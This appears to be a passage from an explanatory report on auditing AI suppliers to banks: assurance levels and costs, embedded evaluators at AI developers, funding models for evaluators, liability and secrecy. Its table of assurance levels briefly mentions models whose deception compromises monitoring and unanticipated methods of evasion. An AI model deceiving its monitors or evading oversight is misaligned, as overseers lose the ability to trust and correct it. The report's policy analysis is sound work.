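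The supplier gave the reviewers full access to its documentation and assigned someone to explain its processes. But those processes were poorly documented, and the supplier did not understand what records an assurance review requires, which are findings a vendor would have little reason to publicize.

Deloitte used its own procedures and gave no formal assurance opinion, because the buyer, its client, hadn't asked for one. Deloitte's case study covers robustness, transparency and governance but includes no fairness results. The buyer therefore got much better evidence about the supplier than an announcement could provide, but none that the model was fair. It could have asked for that evidence in its contract with the reviewers, which is the main advantage of being the client.

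### Auditing the companies behind the models

Many banks' AI systems run on models from companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, and both companies have ISO/IEC 42001 certificates that cover model development, according to Bodkin and colleagues. In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance that would require much closer scrutiny than these certificates do. They also estimated the costs of these levels, but only roughly.

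| Level | Time and access | What auditors could still miss | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months, with queries to several versions and some internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2. Moderate | Months, with partial access to internals, logs and staff | Problems in areas they did not sample, and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
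| 3. High | Years, with full access to all models and continuous monitoring | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year |
| 4. Very high | Continuous, with short-notice inspections and checks on hardware | Methods of evasion that nobody has anticipated | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for developers of the most advanced models, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Level 2 would be especially useful to banks because auditors would reproduce a sample of the developer's own tests and check that the model they examined is the one customers use.

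A customer can draw the wrong conclusion from an accurate audit by applying it to a system the audit didn't cover. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors might examine a developer's best-known product and miss a riskier version elsewhere. They also point out that the same model can behave differently after a change to its instructions, filters or document sources. A bank that builds a loan-file tool on the model makes these changes, so its tool differs from anything the developer's auditor examined.

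The proposed audits focus on misuse, unintended behaviour, information security, and social harms such as addiction. An auditor checking for unintended behaviour might find that a model makes too many errors, which a bank would want to know. But such an audit would not show whether a lender using the model approves enough women for loans.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In October 2026, Anthropic gave six staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. The company compared them to resident bank examiners in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. The comparison fits how close the access is, but METR's staff have that access because Anthropic agreed to it, while bank examiners have theirs by law.

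In November, OpenAI announced similar arrangements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each group works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, worry that such arrangements will make it normal for developers to set the terms of evaluation. They report existing tensions over publishing findings, and doubts about whether evaluators will get enough time and information. Their paper came out too early for them to judge the results.

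Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, a deadline set by the White House, according to Reuters's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due on 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and the companies may hire auditors before there are common criteria to audit against.

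A bank could reasonably use reports from these evaluators and auditors to choose between developers, find known weaknesses, or check whether a developer followed its own release rules. It couldn't use them to show that the bank's summaries match their sources or that the bank's lending is fair. Kalkar and colleagues argue that a finding should apply only to the version, purpose, users and conditions that the evaluator examined. If an evaluator tested a model on English questions and the bank uses a later version to summarise loan files in Spanish, the bank has to do its own testing.

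### Who should pay the evaluator?

Kalkar and colleagues see the same danger in AI companies choosing and paying their own evaluators as in banks paying agencies to rate mortgage securities before the 2008 financial crisis. If one agency refused to give a security the top rating, the bank could go to another. The agencies gave many risky securities top ratings, and investors relied on them until the housing market collapsed.

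The rules for ISO/IEC 42001 certifiers address only part of this problem. They bar a certifier from earning consulting fees from a client, but the client can still choose its certifier and switch to another.

Kalkar and colleagues instead propose a fund that AI companies would have to pay into under published rules. A separately governed administrator would choose the evaluator and pay it for completing agreed stages of work, whatever it found. A company could object to an evaluator's conflict of interest or lack of expertise, but could not pick a replacement. Evaluators could not sell the company advice on fixing its problems.

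One of their models is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which oversees the auditors of listed US companies and is funded by fees those companies must pay by law. It is a good precedent for making an industry pay for oversight, but not for taking away its choice of auditor, because listed companies still hire their own. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority is a closer precedent because it can order a financial firm to pay for an expert review and can choose the reviewer itself.

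The proposal has two weaknesses. Its authors work for organisations that are involved in evaluating AI and could gain from compulsory funding. Qualified evaluators are also scarce and, as the authors acknowledge, many are staff or contractors of the companies under evaluation, so an administrator may have few people to choose from.

Independence also depends on more than who controls the money. Adan and colleagues studied twelve African evaluation projects and found that evaluators who designed their own tests but didn't control the computing power, data, funding and model access were at most partly independent. An evaluator paid from a neutral fund could still lose access to a developer's model.

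According to Kalkar and colleagues, Illinois will require large AI developers to undergo yearly audits by financially independent auditors from 2028, but the audits will cover only catastrophic risks. A California law has created an official status for evaluators but does not require AI companies to use them. Neither law would require a supplier to give a bank an independent fairness test.

### Liability, cost and secrecy

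A bank that relies on a bad certificate may find it hard to recover its losses. ISO/IEC 42006 requires certifiers to have insurance or an equivalent arrangement, but according to a note in the standard, this cover is meant only for failures to comply with ISO/IEC 42001 and excludes product liability. If a certified supplier's credit model turned out to discriminate, the certifier could argue that it had never vouched for the model.

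Making evaluators fully liable would encourage them to be careful, but might drive small ones out of business. If an evaluator earns $400,000 for reviewing a model that 100 banks use, and misses a fault that costs each bank $1 million, the total loss is 250 times the fee. According to Kalkar and colleagues, a draft federal bill would protect evaluators from lawsuits except in cases of wilful misconduct. A careless evaluator would then have little to fear from the courts.

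In Connecticut, a company that passes evaluation under the state's new pilot programme can use the result to support its defence in a civil case. This gives companies a good reason to volunteer, but it also gives them more reason to prefer a lenient evaluator.

Cost is a serious objection to extending these audits to every supplier. A bank with 50 AI suppliers would pay $15 million to have them all audited at the bottom of the level 1 price range. If 100 banks shared the results and split the cost, each would pay $150,000. Each bank would still need to test the systems on its own customers, but the banks wouldn't have to pay 100 evaluators to ask a supplier the same questions about its training data. Kalkar and colleagues also accept that low-risk uses may need no outside evaluator. The bank's own checks can be enough for a model that drafts internal emails, even if the same model needs independent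 evaluation when it screens job applicants.

Suppliers object that evaluators could leak trade secrets or create security risks. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting evaluators examine sensitive material in controlled environments, with penalties for misusing it. The audited company and an oversight body would get the full report, while a customer such as a bank would get the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's secrets. An independent authority would settle disputes over access.

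Too much secrecy can make an audit impossible. Michigan's unemployment agency depended on an outside developer for data about its algorithm, and it failed to give the state's auditor credible, complete and timely information. Kalkar and colleagues therefore want evaluators to be able to report "insufficient evidence" as a formal result, so that a company gains nothing by withholding records. Banks could already apply the same rule to suppliers. If a supplier refuses to share its fairness tests, the bank can record the model's fairness as unknown, and decide whether it would use an in-house model for lending if it had only the same evidence about that model.
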